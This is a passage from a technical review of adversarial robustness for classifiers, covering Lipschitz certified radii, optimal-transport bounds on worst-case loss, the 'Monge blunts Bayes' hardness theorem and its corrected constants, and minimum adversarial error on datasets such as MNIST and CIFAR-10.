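Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Training on heavily altered images may produce a robust network without providing a way to prove its robustness. A linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from any input to its boundary, but that distance may be tiny. For a two-class score h with Lipschitz constant 1, |h(x)| is never more than the distance from x to the boundary, so it can serve as a certified radius. When h is the signed distance to the boundary, |h(x)| equals that distance and is the largest correct certificate possible.

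### Worst-case averages

A designer may also want to limit the average damage when an adversary shifts the whole population of inputs. Let f be a classifier's loss, μ the distribution of the data and r the adversary's budget. The adversary may replace μ with any distribution ν if the transport cost from μ to ν is at most r. Theorem 1 in the 2020 preprint by Cranko and colleagues compares the worst average loss under such a shift with a quantity that training can minimise:

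max over ν of E_ν[f] + Δ = E_μ[f] + r·lip(f).

Here E_μ[f] is the ordinary average loss, lip(f) is the least Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the cost, and Δ is the slack. The right-hand side is the average loss plus a Lipschitz penalty weighted by the adversary's budget. Because Δ is never negative, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst average loss. When Δ is zero, regularisation and distributional robustness are equivalent.

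The upper bound has a short proof that works for any non-negative cost. Let π be the cheapest coupling that turns μ into ν. Then

E_ν[f] − E_μ[f] = ∫ (f(y) − f(x)) dπ(x, y) ≤ lip(f)·∫ c(x, y) dπ(x, y) ≤ r·lip(f).

The theorem's further conditions control the slack. The cost must be closed, which is a mild continuity requirement. It must also be sublinear, which means that it depends only on the difference between the two inputs, doubles when that difference doubles, and obeys the triangle inequality. All norms qualify, as do costs that have different rates for increases and decreases. Edit distance, |ln x − ln y| and the squared distance do not qualify, so the equality covers far fewer costs than the definition of a c-Lipschitz score allows.

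A corollary applies the theorem to labelled data, with an infinite cost for changing a label. The loss is then constrained only between examples with the same label, and lip(f) becomes the largest of the Lipschitz constants for the individual labels. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) contains an earlier version of the theorem with a finite cost κ for changing a label, which allows for some mislabelled data. Once κ is large enough, the adversary does not change any labels and the penalty has the same form.

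A bound on the average loss is a weaker guarantee than a certified radius because it does not identify which inputs are safe. With two classes, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−t·h(x))), where h(x) is the score and the label t is +1 or −1. This loss never changes faster than the score. If the average loss is 0.05 before any shift, the score's Lipschitz constant is 1 and the budget is 0.1, then the average loss after a shift within the budget is at most 0.15. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so the error rate after such a shift is at most 22%.

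With several classes, the loss can change √2 times as fast as the list of scores, for the same reason that √2 appears in the certified radius. The 2018 paper omits this factor when it bounds the cross-entropy loss of a linear layer by the layer's largest singular value. For the two scores x and −x, the singular value is √2, but the loss ln(1 + e^(−2x)) can change at a rate close to 2. The preprint gives the Lipschitz constant of a multi-class loss as "typically at most 1", but the Crammer–Singer loss in its experiments can change √2 times as fast as the scores.

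### Directed costs and the theorem

The theorem needs a correction for asymmetric costs. Moving mass from x to y raises the loss by f(y) − f(x), so the constant must be the smallest λ ≥ 0 with f(y) − f(x) ≤ λ·c(x, y). The preprint bounds f(x) − f(y) instead. For example, suppose that moving up the number line costs 1 per unit and moving down costs 2 per unit, that f(x) = x, and that all the data is at 0. With a budget of 1, the adversary can move everything up to 1, which raises the average loss to 1. The preprint's constant comes from the downward moves and is ½, so its formula gives a worst-case average loss of only ½.

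The 2021 conference version by Cranko and colleagues limits |f(x) − f(y)|, which restores the upper bound, but the equality no longer holds. For f(x) = −x, the adversary has to move the data down and can reach a loss of only ½, while the formula gives 1. Under the theorem, these values should be equal because the loss is convex. Limiting f(y) − f(x) gives the correct value in both examples. For symmetric costs, including all norms, the three versions agree.

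### Convex losses and the slack

The slack vanishes for convex losses because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a line. Take f(x) = max(0, |x| − 10), which is flat near zero and has slope 1 beyond 10, with all the data at 0 and a budget of 2. Moving all the data by 2 leaves the loss at 0. But the adversary can move 1% of the data by 200, which is also an average of 2, and raise the average loss to 0.01 · 190 = 1.9. Moving 0.1% by 2,000 raises it to 1.99. As the fraction shrinks, the average loss approaches 2, which is the budget times the Lipschitz constant.

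This strategy works only if the adversary can move a small fraction of the points arbitrarily far. Images have pixel values between 0 and 1, which rules this out, so the bound can be loose even for a convex loss. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) therefore states the equality for convex losses on the whole of d-dimensional space.

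A loss that levels off can also leave slack in the bound. Let f(x) = min(|x|, 1), with all the data at 0 and a budget of 2. The ordinary loss is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound is 2. But the loss never exceeds 1, and the adversary reaches that value by moving all the data to 1, which uses only half the budget. The worst-case loss is therefore 1, and the slack is 1. With a budget of ½, the adversary moves half of the data to 1, so the worst-case loss and the bound are both ½ and there is no slack.

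For losses that are not convex, Cranko and colleagues bound the slack using the convex envelope of f, the largest closed convex function that never exceeds f. If the envelope is nearly as steep as f and close to it on the data, the slack is small. In the example, the envelope is the constant 0, because a convex function on the whole line that never exceeds 1 must be constant. The bound on the slack is then r·lip(f) = 2, the entire penalty, so it is uninformative. The same happens for every bounded loss on the whole space.

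The papers also prove that their slack bound is tight, meaning that some data distribution attains it. The proof places all the data at the point where the loss is highest, so the adversary can't increase the loss and the whole penalty is slack. The result is correct, but it gives no reason to expect the penalty to be close to the true worst case for a trained network, whose loss is generally not convex in the input.

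### Fixed budgets and average budgets

In adversarial training, the adversary has the same budget for every input, whereas the distributional adversary has to stay within the budget only on average. If half of the inputs lie 0.1 from the decision boundary and the other half 0.3, an adversary with a fixed budget of 0.2 per input can bring only the first half to the boundary. With an average budget of 0.2, it can bring all of them there by moving each input in the first half by 0.1 and each input in the second by 0.3.

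Theorem 2 of the 2020 preprint puts these adversaries in order. Let g(x) be the budget that an adversary assigns to input x. For a norm as the cost,

E_μ[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of f(x + δ)] ≤ sup over g with E_μ[g] ≤ r of E_μ[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ g(x) of f(x + δ)] ≤ sup over ν of E_ν[f].

The first quantity is the usual adversarial risk, which adversarial training targets. The first inequality holds because g(x) = r is a permitted allocation of the budget. The second holds because moving each input to its worst permitted position produces a distribution whose transport cost is at most r. Together with Theorem 1, these inequalities imply that the average loss plus r·lip(f) is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound.

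The earlier paper, from 2018, proves a similar inequality for any closed set of perturbations, where r is the size of the largest perturbation in the set. The inequality therefore also covers an adversary who can only brighten an image or paste a sticker onto one corner.

The link between the penalty and the adversarial risk does not depend on optimal transport. For any perturbation δ within the budget r, f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + lip(f)·r, and averaging over x gives the same bound for the adversarial risk. According to the 2018 paper, Cisse and colleagues had already noted a very similar bound. The two theorems go further by showing that the same penalty also protects against the stronger adversary who can divide the budget unevenly.

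The second inequality in the chain becomes an equality if f is continuous and the data distribution has compact support and no atoms (single points with positive mass). Cranko and colleagues write that a finite training set satisfies the concentration assumption because every finite set is compact. But each training example is an atom, so the equality can fail for the distribution used in training. In the example with f(x) = max(0, |x| − 10) and all the data at 0, an adversary with a budget of 2 who has to move the whole atom together leaves the loss at 0, while one who can split it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 2.

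For deep networks, the forerunner replaces lip(f) with the product of the layers' constants and the constant of the loss. It uses the result to justify setting the weight of a Lipschitz penalty to the adversary's budget. Other researchers had chosen this weight by trial and error. The choice is sound only if the product is close to the true constant. With AlexNet's product of 793,000 and a budget of 36/255, the penalty would be about 112,000, which is far larger than any ordinary loss. To connect the product with a penalty already in use, the paper then bounds it by the average of the layers' constants, each raised to the power of the number of layers, which loosens the bound further. For example, two layers with constants 2 and ½ have a product of 1, but the average of their squares is 2.125.

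Cranko and colleagues measured the total gap between adversarial risk and penalized loss in a simulation. They generated 100 random functions, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on MNIST digits, with weights between −2 and 2. They attacked each function with a gradient method, using a budget of 3 in ℓ2 or 0.3 in ℓ∞, and compared the adversarial risk they found with the average loss plus the penalty. The two values were close for nearly all the functions. The theoretical bound on the gap is uninformative here because the functions are bounded, so the simulation is the better evidence. But trained networks may behave differently, since these functions were random and smooth, with bumps as wide as the median distance between digits.

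### Squared costs and the dual form

Only constant functions are Lipschitz with respect to the squared distance on a connected domain, so Theorem 1 has nothing to offer when the budget limits the average squared distance. The worst average loss can still be finite, and a dual form gives its value. Shafiee and colleagues state it for general costs:

max over ν of E_ν[f] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E_μ[ max over z of (f(z) − λ·c(x, z)) ] }.

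The cost here must be zero only when the two inputs are the same, and both the cost and the loss must meet mild continuity conditions. The adversary may move each input x to any z, but the multiplier λ penalizes each unit of cost. The term λr accounts for the budget.

The Lipschitz penalty corresponds to choosing the multiplier λ = lip(f). Moving an input then raises f by at most λ times the transport cost, so the inner maximum is f(x) and the expression in braces is E_μ[f] + r·lip(f). This bound can be loose because another λ may give a smaller value. For f(x) = min(|x|, 1), with all data at 0 and a budget of r = 2, λ = 1 gives 2, but λ = 0 gives 1, the true worst case.

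Under a squared cost, no finite multiplier λ stops the adversary from moving, because very short moves cost almost nothing, but a positive λ can keep the moves short. Take f(x) = x, all the data at 0, and c(x, z) = (x − z)². The expression z − λz² is greatest at z = 1/(2λ), where it equals 1/(4λ). With r = 0.04, the total 0.04λ + 1/(4λ) is smallest at λ = 2.5, where it is 0.2. This is correct, since moving all the data by 0.2 costs exactly 0.04.

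An ordinary Lipschitz constant also gives a bound here. The average distance the mass travels is at most the square root of the average squared distance, so if f has constant L with respect to the norm, its worst average is at most E_μ[f] + L√r. This bound is exact in this example.

Shafiee and colleagues derive a bound that depends less on the steepest slope. For the squared Euclidean distance and a smooth loss whose gradient has Lipschitz constant M, the worst average is at most

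E_μ[f] + √r·(E_μ[‖∇f‖²])^½ + (r/2)·M.

The middle term uses the gradient's typical size on the data, and a steep region elsewhere affects the bound only through M. The loss f(x) = x²/2 has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, but when all the data lie at 0, the formula gives r/2, which is the exact worst case. The formula also gives r/2 for f(x) = −x²/2, although the true worst case is 0 because the data already lie at the peak. Shafiee and colleagues use this function, with cubed distances, to show that their bounds can overestimate the worst case.

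Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) based the training method in *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* on the dual form. They choose λ in advance and train the network to minimise the average of max over z of (f(z) − λ·c(x, z)). A squared cost can make the inner search reliable. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant M and λ is greater than M/2, then f(z) − λ‖x − z‖² is strictly concave in z, so gradient ascent finds its single peak. Standard adversarial training does not have this guarantee. One value of λ also gives a bound for every budget r, equal to λr plus the average of the inner maxima.

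The assurance covers only a weak adversary. For a loss with slope 1, the worst z is only 1/(2λ) away from x, so λ = 50 yields perturbations of 0.01. M is also hard to bound for a deep network and does not exist for most ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. Cranko and colleagues (2018) describe the certificate as difficult to work with in practice and note that Sinha and colleagues resorted to choosing hyperparameters heuristically.

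### Experiments with kernel machines

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so Cranko and colleagues tested Lipschitz regularisation on kernel machines instead. A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to stored examples, and training chooses the weights. With the Gaussian kernel, the similarity between x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

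The constraint must keep the gradient's length below a limit L at every input. Checking random inputs is impractical in high dimensions. For the function ½(v·x)² on the unit ball, the gradient comes close to its maximum length only near two opposite points, and the chance that a random input is near either one shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Cranko and colleagues therefore replace the maximum over inputs with a maximum over a larger set of unit vectors in the kernel's function space. This new maximum is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and an upper bound on the gradient's squared length. The constraint on the weights remains convex.

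Some entries of this matrix have no exact formula and must be estimated from sampled points. For Gaussian and periodic kernels, the number of samples required grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and only logarithmically with the dimension. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability.

In practice they used a faster procedure without such a guarantee. After each round of training, they ran a local search for the steepest point of the current score and added that point to the constraints. A local search can miss the steepest point, so the slope it finds is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

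The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test examples each. They compared two kernel machines, one with a Gaussian kernel and one with an "inverse" kernel stacked in five layers, with two baseline versions of the Parseval network of Cisse and colleagues. Both baselines had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, but one used ReLU activations and the other used MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs. All four methods had the same limit on the Lipschitz constant, 100 for ℓ2 and 1,000 for ℓ∞.

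Each attack took 100 gradient steps from a random starting point, with budgets from 1 to 6 in ℓ2 and from 0.1 to 0.6 in ℓ∞. The Gaussian kernel machine had higher accuracy under attack than both Parseval networks on all three datasets, in both norms, and with both loss functions used to guide the attacks. The inverse kernel did only about as well as the ReLU network. Cranko and colleagues plot these accuracies against budget and report no certified accuracy. With a limit of 100, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1 would require a margin of about 141.

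A model can look robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for attacks. Models with Gaussian kernels could have this problem, since at a distance of 5σ the similarity has fallen to about 0.000004 and the score is almost flat. Cranko and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that small ones did not slow the attack, and ran several checks. Larger budgets made attacks more successful, ten steps worked much better than one, and random perturbations were much weaker than gradient attacks. They also attacked ten MNIST digits with an ℓ2 budget of 8, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. These attacks succeeded in 89 of 90 cases, and the altered images resembled the target digits. The checks make it less likely that poor gradients explain the robustness, but a stronger attack might still succeed at smaller budgets.

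The CIFAR-10 result is narrower than the other two. A residual network first converted each photograph into 512 features, and all four methods trained on these features. The attacks also changed the features directly, rather than the pixels. Nothing limited the Lipschitz constant of the residual network. If it stretched some differences by a factor of 100, a feature change of 1 could come from a pixel change of 0.01, so robustness to feature changes would imply little about robustness to altered photographs.

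The comparison also does not show how much of the advantage came from the Lipschitz constraint, because none of the four methods was a Gaussian kernel machine without it, and the inverse kernel had the same constraint but gained little. Both constraints used norms, so the experiments did not test the more general costs that the theorem covers.

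## A proof that strong adversaries defeat every Lipschitz classifier

A Lipschitz constraint protects a classifier's labels by limiting its scores, but small scores mean low confidence. Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2018) used this low confidence to prove a limit on Lipschitz classifiers in *Monge beats Bayes*, the preprint of *Monge blunts Bayes*. If an adversary can bring the two classes close together, as measured by a transport cost, then every score that is Lipschitz for that cost has nearly the same loss as a classifier that ignores its input. They call this defeat, but a defeated classifier may still label every input correctly, because defeat is defined by the loss.

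### Proper losses and the classifier that knows nothing

The theorem covers losses that evaluate the probability p a classifier assigns to an input being positive. The logarithmic loss, for example, is −ln p if the input is positive and −ln(1 − p) if it is negative. A loss is proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Suppose that 70% of the messages containing a certain phrase are spam. Under the logarithmic loss, predicting 0.7 for these messages gives an average loss of 0.611, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.765. The absolute error is not proper, because its average for these messages is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1.

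A link function converts the probability p into a score h. With h = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithmic loss becomes the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−t·h)), where the label t is +1 or −1. Let L(p) be the least average loss a classifier can reach when the true probability is p. The canonical link of a proper loss is −L′(p), which for the logarithmic loss is ln(p/(1 − p)). For the square loss, L(p) = p(1 − p), so the canonical link is 2p − 1.

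The classifier that knows nothing states p = ½ for every input. Its loss is ℓ° = L(½), which is ln 2, or about 0.693, for the logarithmic loss and ¼ for the square loss. No adversary can change this value, because the classifier ignores its input. Let A be the set of transformations available to the adversary. A set H of scores is ε-defeated if

min over h in H of E[ max over a in A of ℓ(t, h(a(x))) ] ≥ (1 − ε)·ℓ°.

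With ε = 0.1 and the logarithmic loss, even the best score in H then has a loss of at least 0.624 under attack.

This benchmark suits classes of equal size. If 90% of the inputs are positive, a classifier that always outputs 0.9 has a loss of 0.325 whatever the adversary does, so no adversary can ε-defeat a set containing this classifier for any ε below 0.53.

### The gap between average scores

Theorem 2 of *Monge blunts Bayes* (Theorem 3 in the preprint) reduces defeat to a single number. Take equally frequent classes and a proper loss with its canonical link, and assume that a certain and correct prediction costs nothing. For a transformation a, let G(a) be the largest amount, over all h in H, by which the average score of the transformed positives exceeds that of the transformed negatives. Then

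loss under attack ≥ ℓ° − G(a)/4 for every a in A.

If H contains −h whenever it contains h, G is an integral probability metric, a distance between distributions that depends on which functions can be used to tell them apart. If H is the set of all scores that are 1-Lipschitz for a norm, G is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the transformed classes.

An adversary can minimise G without knowing which loss the learner uses, but how small G has to be depends on the loss. A 10% defeat needs G ≤ 0.277 for the logarithmic loss and G ≤ 0.1 for the square loss. An adversary that reaches 0.1 therefore defeats learners who use either one, including those who choose between the two during training. The bound applies to the best score in H, so no learning algorithm can get around it, even with more data or computing power.

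### From transport cost to loss

The proof for the logistic case with equal classes uses only a tangent line and a coupling. Let h be K-Lipschitz with respect to c, and let a be a transformation after which the transport cost from the positive class P to the negative class N is at most δ. Cranko and colleagues call an adversary with such a transformation δ-Monge efficient.

The logistic loss is convex in the score, so it lies above its tangent at zero:

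ln(1 + e^(−t·h)) ≥ ln 2 − t·h/2.

Averaging over the two classes, each with weight ½, gives

average loss ≥ ln 2 − ¼·( E_P[h(a(x))] − E_N[h(a(y))] ).

Now pair positives x with negatives y by the cheapest coupling π. The difference in brackets is the average of h(a(x)) − h(a(y)) over these pairs, and the Lipschitz condition limits each term:

E_P[h(a(x))] − E_N[h(a(y))] ≤ K·∫ c(a(x), a(y)) dπ(x, y) ≤ Kδ.

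Together these steps give

average loss ≥ ln 2 − Kδ/4.

With K = 1 and δ = 0.5 the loss is at least 0.568, compared with 0.693 for knowing nothing.

This proof, like that of the certified radius, works for asymmetric costs and for costs that violate the triangle inequality. General costs can make a classifier easy to defeat. Suppose a filter has to separate messages about the Polish language from messages about furniture polish, and its designer has assigned zero cost to changes of capitalization. If the messages in the two classes differ only in the capital P, the transport cost between them is zero, and every Lipschitz score has a loss of at least ln 2 even without an adversary. By contrast, if every coupling has to use some pairs with infinite cost, δ is infinite and the bound is trivial.

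A tangent is accurate only near the point where it touches, and the bound drops below zero once Kδ exceeds 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. Applying convexity to the two class averages directly, by Jensen's inequality, gives a sharper result:

average loss ≥ ln(1 + e^(−Kδ/2)).

For Kδ = 0.5 this is 0.576 instead of 0.568. For Kδ = 4 it is still 0.127, while the tangent gives no useful bound. No better bound that depends only on Kδ is possible, because two single-point classes attain this one.

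### A factor of two in the printed theorem

Theorem 9 of *Monge blunts Bayes* (Theorem 10 in the preprint) extends the argument to other proper losses, other links and unequal classes. It uses the two-function condition of Definition 8, with u = πg and v = (1 − π)g, where π is the share of positives and g converts a score to the canonical scale. Let γ be the average loss of a classifier that is always certain and always right. According to the theorem, H is ε-defeated if the adversary reaches

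δ ≤ (4εℓ° − 2γ)/K.

The constant is wrong. Let Δ be the largest value, over H, of π times the average positive score minus (1 − π) times the average negative score, all on the canonical scale. The general lower bound requires 2γ + Δ ≤ 2εℓ°, by the paper's own definitions. The proof of the Lipschitz theorem writes γ + ½Δ on the left instead. Since Δ ≤ Kδ, the correct condition is

δ ≤ 2(εℓ° − γ)/K.

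For the logarithmic and square losses, γ is zero, and the adversary has to bring the classes twice as close together as the printed theorem requires.

A small example confirms this. All the positives are at 0.25, all the negatives are at −0.25, the adversary does nothing, and the score is h(x) = x. The transport cost is 0.5. With equal classes, u and v are both half the score, so the theorem's K is ½. The printed condition implies a loss of at least 0.631, but the actual loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.25)), or 0.576. The corrected condition gives a lower bound of 0.568, which is consistent with the actual loss.

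The preprint is also inconsistent on this point. For equal classes and kernel machines, Corollary 5 gives half the value that Corollary 4 implies for the same quantity. A later corollary, for equal classes and scores with an ordinary Lipschitz constant, has the right factor when γ is zero. The correction changes how much the adversary has to do, but not the form of the theorem.

### Defeated classifiers with correct labels

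In the two-point example, h(x) = x labels both classes correctly, and each input has a certified radius of 0.25, yet the loss is 83% of what a score of 0 everywhere would give. The score 20x gives the same labels and certified radii, with a loss of 0.0067. The theorem therefore limits confidence at a fixed K but implies no lower bound on the number of errors.

This limit matters in practice because most networks train on losses that reward confidence. *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport With Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, 2021) describes Lipschitz-constrained networks as harder to train with classical losses and replaces those losses with one derived from transport duality.

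The adversary in the example also left every input unchanged. For any data, this transformation gives a bound on the ordinary loss. If the transport cost between the original classes is W, no K-Lipschitz score can have an average loss below ln(1 + e^(−KW/2)). When KW is small, the Lipschitz constraint alone keeps the loss high, even without an attack.

The theorem also does not limit how far the adversary may move an input. The cost c measures the distance between the transformed classes, not the size of the change. An adversary who maps every photograph to the same grey square reaches δ = 0 and defeats every classifier. If c is a norm and the adversary can move each input by at most r, then moving both inputs in a pair reduces the distance between them by at most 2r, so the transport cost between the classes also falls by at most 2r. If the classes start 3 apart and r is 0.1, they stay at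 least 2.8 apart. With K = 5, the sharper bound is then about 0.001, which is no obstacle to learning. The hardness theorem and the certified radius are compatible because small perturbations can bring the classes close together only if they were already close.

### Why a smaller constant makes defeat easier

For a fixed ε, the permitted δ grows as K shrinks, so a smoother classifier is easier to defeat. Cranko and colleagues call this surprising, because classical bounds on generalization (a trained model's performance on new data) favour small Lipschitz constants. They suggest it may point to an advantage of deep networks, which typically have larger constants than shallow ones. They also observe that the learner gains nothing by stating a larger K than necessary. Only the product K·c enters the condition, so doubling K and halving the cost c leaves the set of permitted scores unchanged.

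The suggestion about deep networks does not follow. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with a large K, but a large K does not protect the classifier. In the two-point example, an adversary who moves the positive input from 0.25 to −0.1 raises its loss from 0.0067 to 2.13 under the score 20x, but only from 0.576 to 0.744 under the score x.

The penalized loss from the previous section, an upper bound on the worst average loss, shows the two effects of K together. For the score Kx on the two points and an average budget of r, it is

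ln(1 + e^(−K/4)) + rK.

Let r be 0.05. At K = 1 the total is 0.626, mostly because the scores have low confidence. At K = 20 it is 1.007, and nearly all of that is the penalty. The minimum is 0.500, at K = 4 ln 4, or about 5.5. The hardness theorem gives a lower bound on the first term, and the protection proof uses the second to limit the damage. Reducing K helps only until the loss of confidence outweighs the gain in stability.

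### Mixing inputs and repeating weak attacks

Cranko and colleagues give a simple family of adversaries that reach any δ above zero. They adapted it from mixup, a training method in which Zhang and colleagues blended pairs of training examples. The adversary fixes one input x* and replaces every x by

a(x) = λx + (1 − λ)x*.

This multiplies every distance between inputs by λ, so for a norm cost the transport cost between the classes falls from W to λW. To bring it down to the target δ, the adversary needs λ ≤ δ/W. If W is 4 and δ is 0.5, λ can be at most ⅛. Every input then moves at least seven eighths of the way to x*, which would be obvious in photographs.

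A variant blends the positives with one point x⁺ and the negatives with another point x⁻. If x⁺ and x⁻ are close together, this also brings the classes together, and the theorem covers it because the adversary may choose a different transformation for each labelled example. Cranko and colleagues argue informally that ordinary adversarial training approximates such an adversary, since raising the loss tends to push each class towards the other. The comparison holds for the direction in which the classes move, but how close they come depends on the budget, and a budget small enough to keep the changes invisible may barely move them.

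Theorem 12 builds a strong adversary out of a weak one. It concerns kernel machines, which compute a score as an inner product ⟨h, Φ(x)⟩ between a learned vector h and a feature vector Φ(x). If the length of h is at most R, then the score is R-Lipschitz with respect to the feature distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖, which need not be a norm of x − y. Suppose the adversary has one transformation that reduces every feature distance by at least a small fraction η. Applying it J times reduces the transport cost from W to at most (1 − η)^J·W, so the adversary reaches δ once

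J ≥ ln(W/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η)).

With η = 0.01, reducing the cost from 10 to 0.1 takes 459 repetitions. Cranko and colleagues present this as a negative counterpart of boosting, a technique that combines many weak predictors into an accurate one.

The proof's starting assumption is stronger than it looks, because one transformation has to shrink the distance between all pairs of inputs at once, including pairs that are far apart, and the adversary has to be free to repeat it. Blending every input with x* at λ = 0.99 meets this condition when the features are the inputs themselves. After 459 rounds, each input has moved 99% of the way to x*. An adversary with a fixed budget per photograph would have to stop long before that.

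### Experiments with linear classifiers

The preprint includes an experiment on the interval from 0 to 1. The positive density is proportional to exp(−(x − 0.2)²/0.1²) and the negative density to exp(−(x − 0.6)²/0.2²). The adversary moves every input a fraction α of the way to the overall mean m:

a(x) = (1 − α)x + αm.

Cranko and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a linear score wx + b to clean and to transformed data, and computed its expected loss on both. They repeated this for a range of α and computed the transport cost by solving a linear program on a discretised interval.

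The transport cost fell towards zero as α approached 1, as the theory requires. Training on clean data and testing on transformed data gave the highest loss throughout. Training on transformed data gave a lower loss, whether the test data were transformed or clean. Cranko and colleagues concluded that such training may be useful when nobody knows whether someone will tamper with the test data.

They also saw the weights grow sharply for α above 0.8, and took this as a possible sign of vanishing margins. The contraction alone would produce such growth. A line with slope w/(1 − α) and a suitable constant gives every transformed input exactly the score that wx + b gave the original, so a learner with unrestricted weights can undo the attack for any α below 1. The required slope is 5 times the original at α = 0.8 and 20 times at α = 0.95. A cap on K would prevent this, and the theorem depends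 on that cap. Unrestricted logistic regression therefore does not test the theorem, although it shows how a learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion by increasing its weights.

Another experiment used handwritten digits from the USPS collection, again with linear classifiers. In the abstract of the conference version, Cranko and colleagues write that their toy experiments show that training against this kind of adversary, with a sufficient budget, improves generalization. This is evidence about training on transformed data. Neither experiment used a deep network or imposed a Lipschitz constraint for a cost other than a norm, so they don't show whether such a constraint would help.

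### Limits that hold for every classifier

Other work drops the Lipschitz condition and counts errors. Bhagoji and colleagues use their cost of 0 for two inputs that the adversary can make identical and 1 for any other pair. Let C be the resulting transport cost between two equally frequent classes. Their Theorem 1 gives the least error rate under attack that any classifier can achieve:

minimum error = (1 − C)/2.

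An example shows why, with positives at 0 and 10, negatives at 1 and 20, and an adversary with a budget of 0.5. The adversary can turn both 0 and 1 into 0.5, and no classifier can label 0.5 correctly for both. The best coupling pairs 0 with 1 at no cost and 10 with 20 at a cost of 1, so C is ½ and the minimum error is ¼. On finite sets, the theorem amounts to a classical result about matchings: the largest number of indistinguishable pairs that share no input equals the smallest number of errors. For a restricted set of classifiers, such as Lipschitz or linear ones, the formula gives only a lower bound on the minimum error.

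For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is optimal. The adversary's best attack shifts each class by a constant vector towards the other. In one dimension, with means at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the minimum error is 2.3% without an adversary, 15.9% with a budget of 0.5, and 50% with a budget of 1.

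The best classifier can depend on how far the adversary can move an input. Suppose an input has two independent features. The first has class means ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has class means ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. Without an adversary, the best classifier relies heavily on the second feature and misclassifies 1.3% of inputs. If the adversary can change each feature by 0.1, it can make the second feature uninformative, and the error of that classifier rises to 34%. The best classifier against this adversary ignores the second feature. Its error is 18% under attack and 16% on clean inputs. Whatever the training method, a classifier that is optimal against this adversary is nearly fifteen percentage points less accurate on clean inputs than the best classifier without an adversary.

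The Gaussian example also shows how this kind of limit differs from the Lipschitz theorem. In one dimension with a budget of 0.5, the shifted means are 1 apart, so a score with K = 1 has a logistic loss of at least 0.474 however narrow the classes are. But as the standard deviation shrinks, the minimum error goes to zero, and a steeper score can have few errors and a small loss.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, reach a similar formula by a simpler proof, using transport duality for costs that take only the values 0 and 1. They also show that letting an adversary move each input by at most ε has the same effect on the average loss as letting it move the distribution of each class by at most ε in ∞-Wasserstein distance. That distance is the longest move in the best transport plan, whereas the 1-Wasserstein distance is the average move.

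García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim later extended the transport formulation from two classes to many in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, using a plan that couples all the class distributions at once. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) replaces the error rate with surrogate losses, the smoother losses used in training. It proves strong duality, meaning that the value of the game does not depend on whether the learner or the adversary commits first. Cranko and colleagues had needed only the easier inequality, that fixing the adversary's transformation first never overstates the loss. The duality result also implies that certain attacks are the strongest possible against every function that minimises the adversarial loss. This offers an explanation for why perturbations transfer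 between separately trained networks, which the layer bounds of Szegedy and colleagues did not explain.

The error formula holds for any data distribution, so researchers can compute the minimum error for real training sets. Pydi and Jog did this for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They obtained non-zero minimum errors, so no classifier could get every training image right under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the minimum with the error of robustly trained networks on the first three datasets. The gap grew with the budget and was especially large for CIFAR-10. The minimum for a sample tends to be lower than the minimum for the population it came from, because the best classifier for the sample can fit chance patterns in it. Part of the gap may therefore be error that no classifier could avoid on the population. The formula is exact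 for the sample itself. If every two images from different classes are more than twice the budget apart, C is 1 and some classifier makes no errors on the sample under attack.

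## Whether accurate Lipschitz classifiers exist and networks can represent them

When a gap separates two classes, a short formula gives a score that labels both correctly and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Let dist(x, P) be the distance from x to the nearest positive input and dist(x, N) the distance to the nearest negative one. The score is

h(x) = ½·( dist(x, N) − dist(x, P) ).

Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so h also changes by at most that length. On a positive input, dist(x, P) is zero, so h is half the distance to the negatives. If the classes are at least 2r apart, every input therefore has a margin and a certified radius of at least r. Suppose the positives fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the negatives fill the interval from 3 to 4. The boundary is then at 2, and the inputs 1 and 3 both have a certified radius of 1. No classifier can give both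 a larger certified radius, because they are only 2 apart.

A narrow gap between classes reduces the margin but still allows a constant of 1. The constant has to grow only if the scores must reach fixed values. Scoring one input 1 and another −1 at distance d requires a constant of at least 2/d. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a network must therefore have a steep slope to fit closely spaced training points of different classes. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that rescaling gives any ordinary network a constant of 1 without changing its predicted labels. They also trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on randomly assigned labels for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

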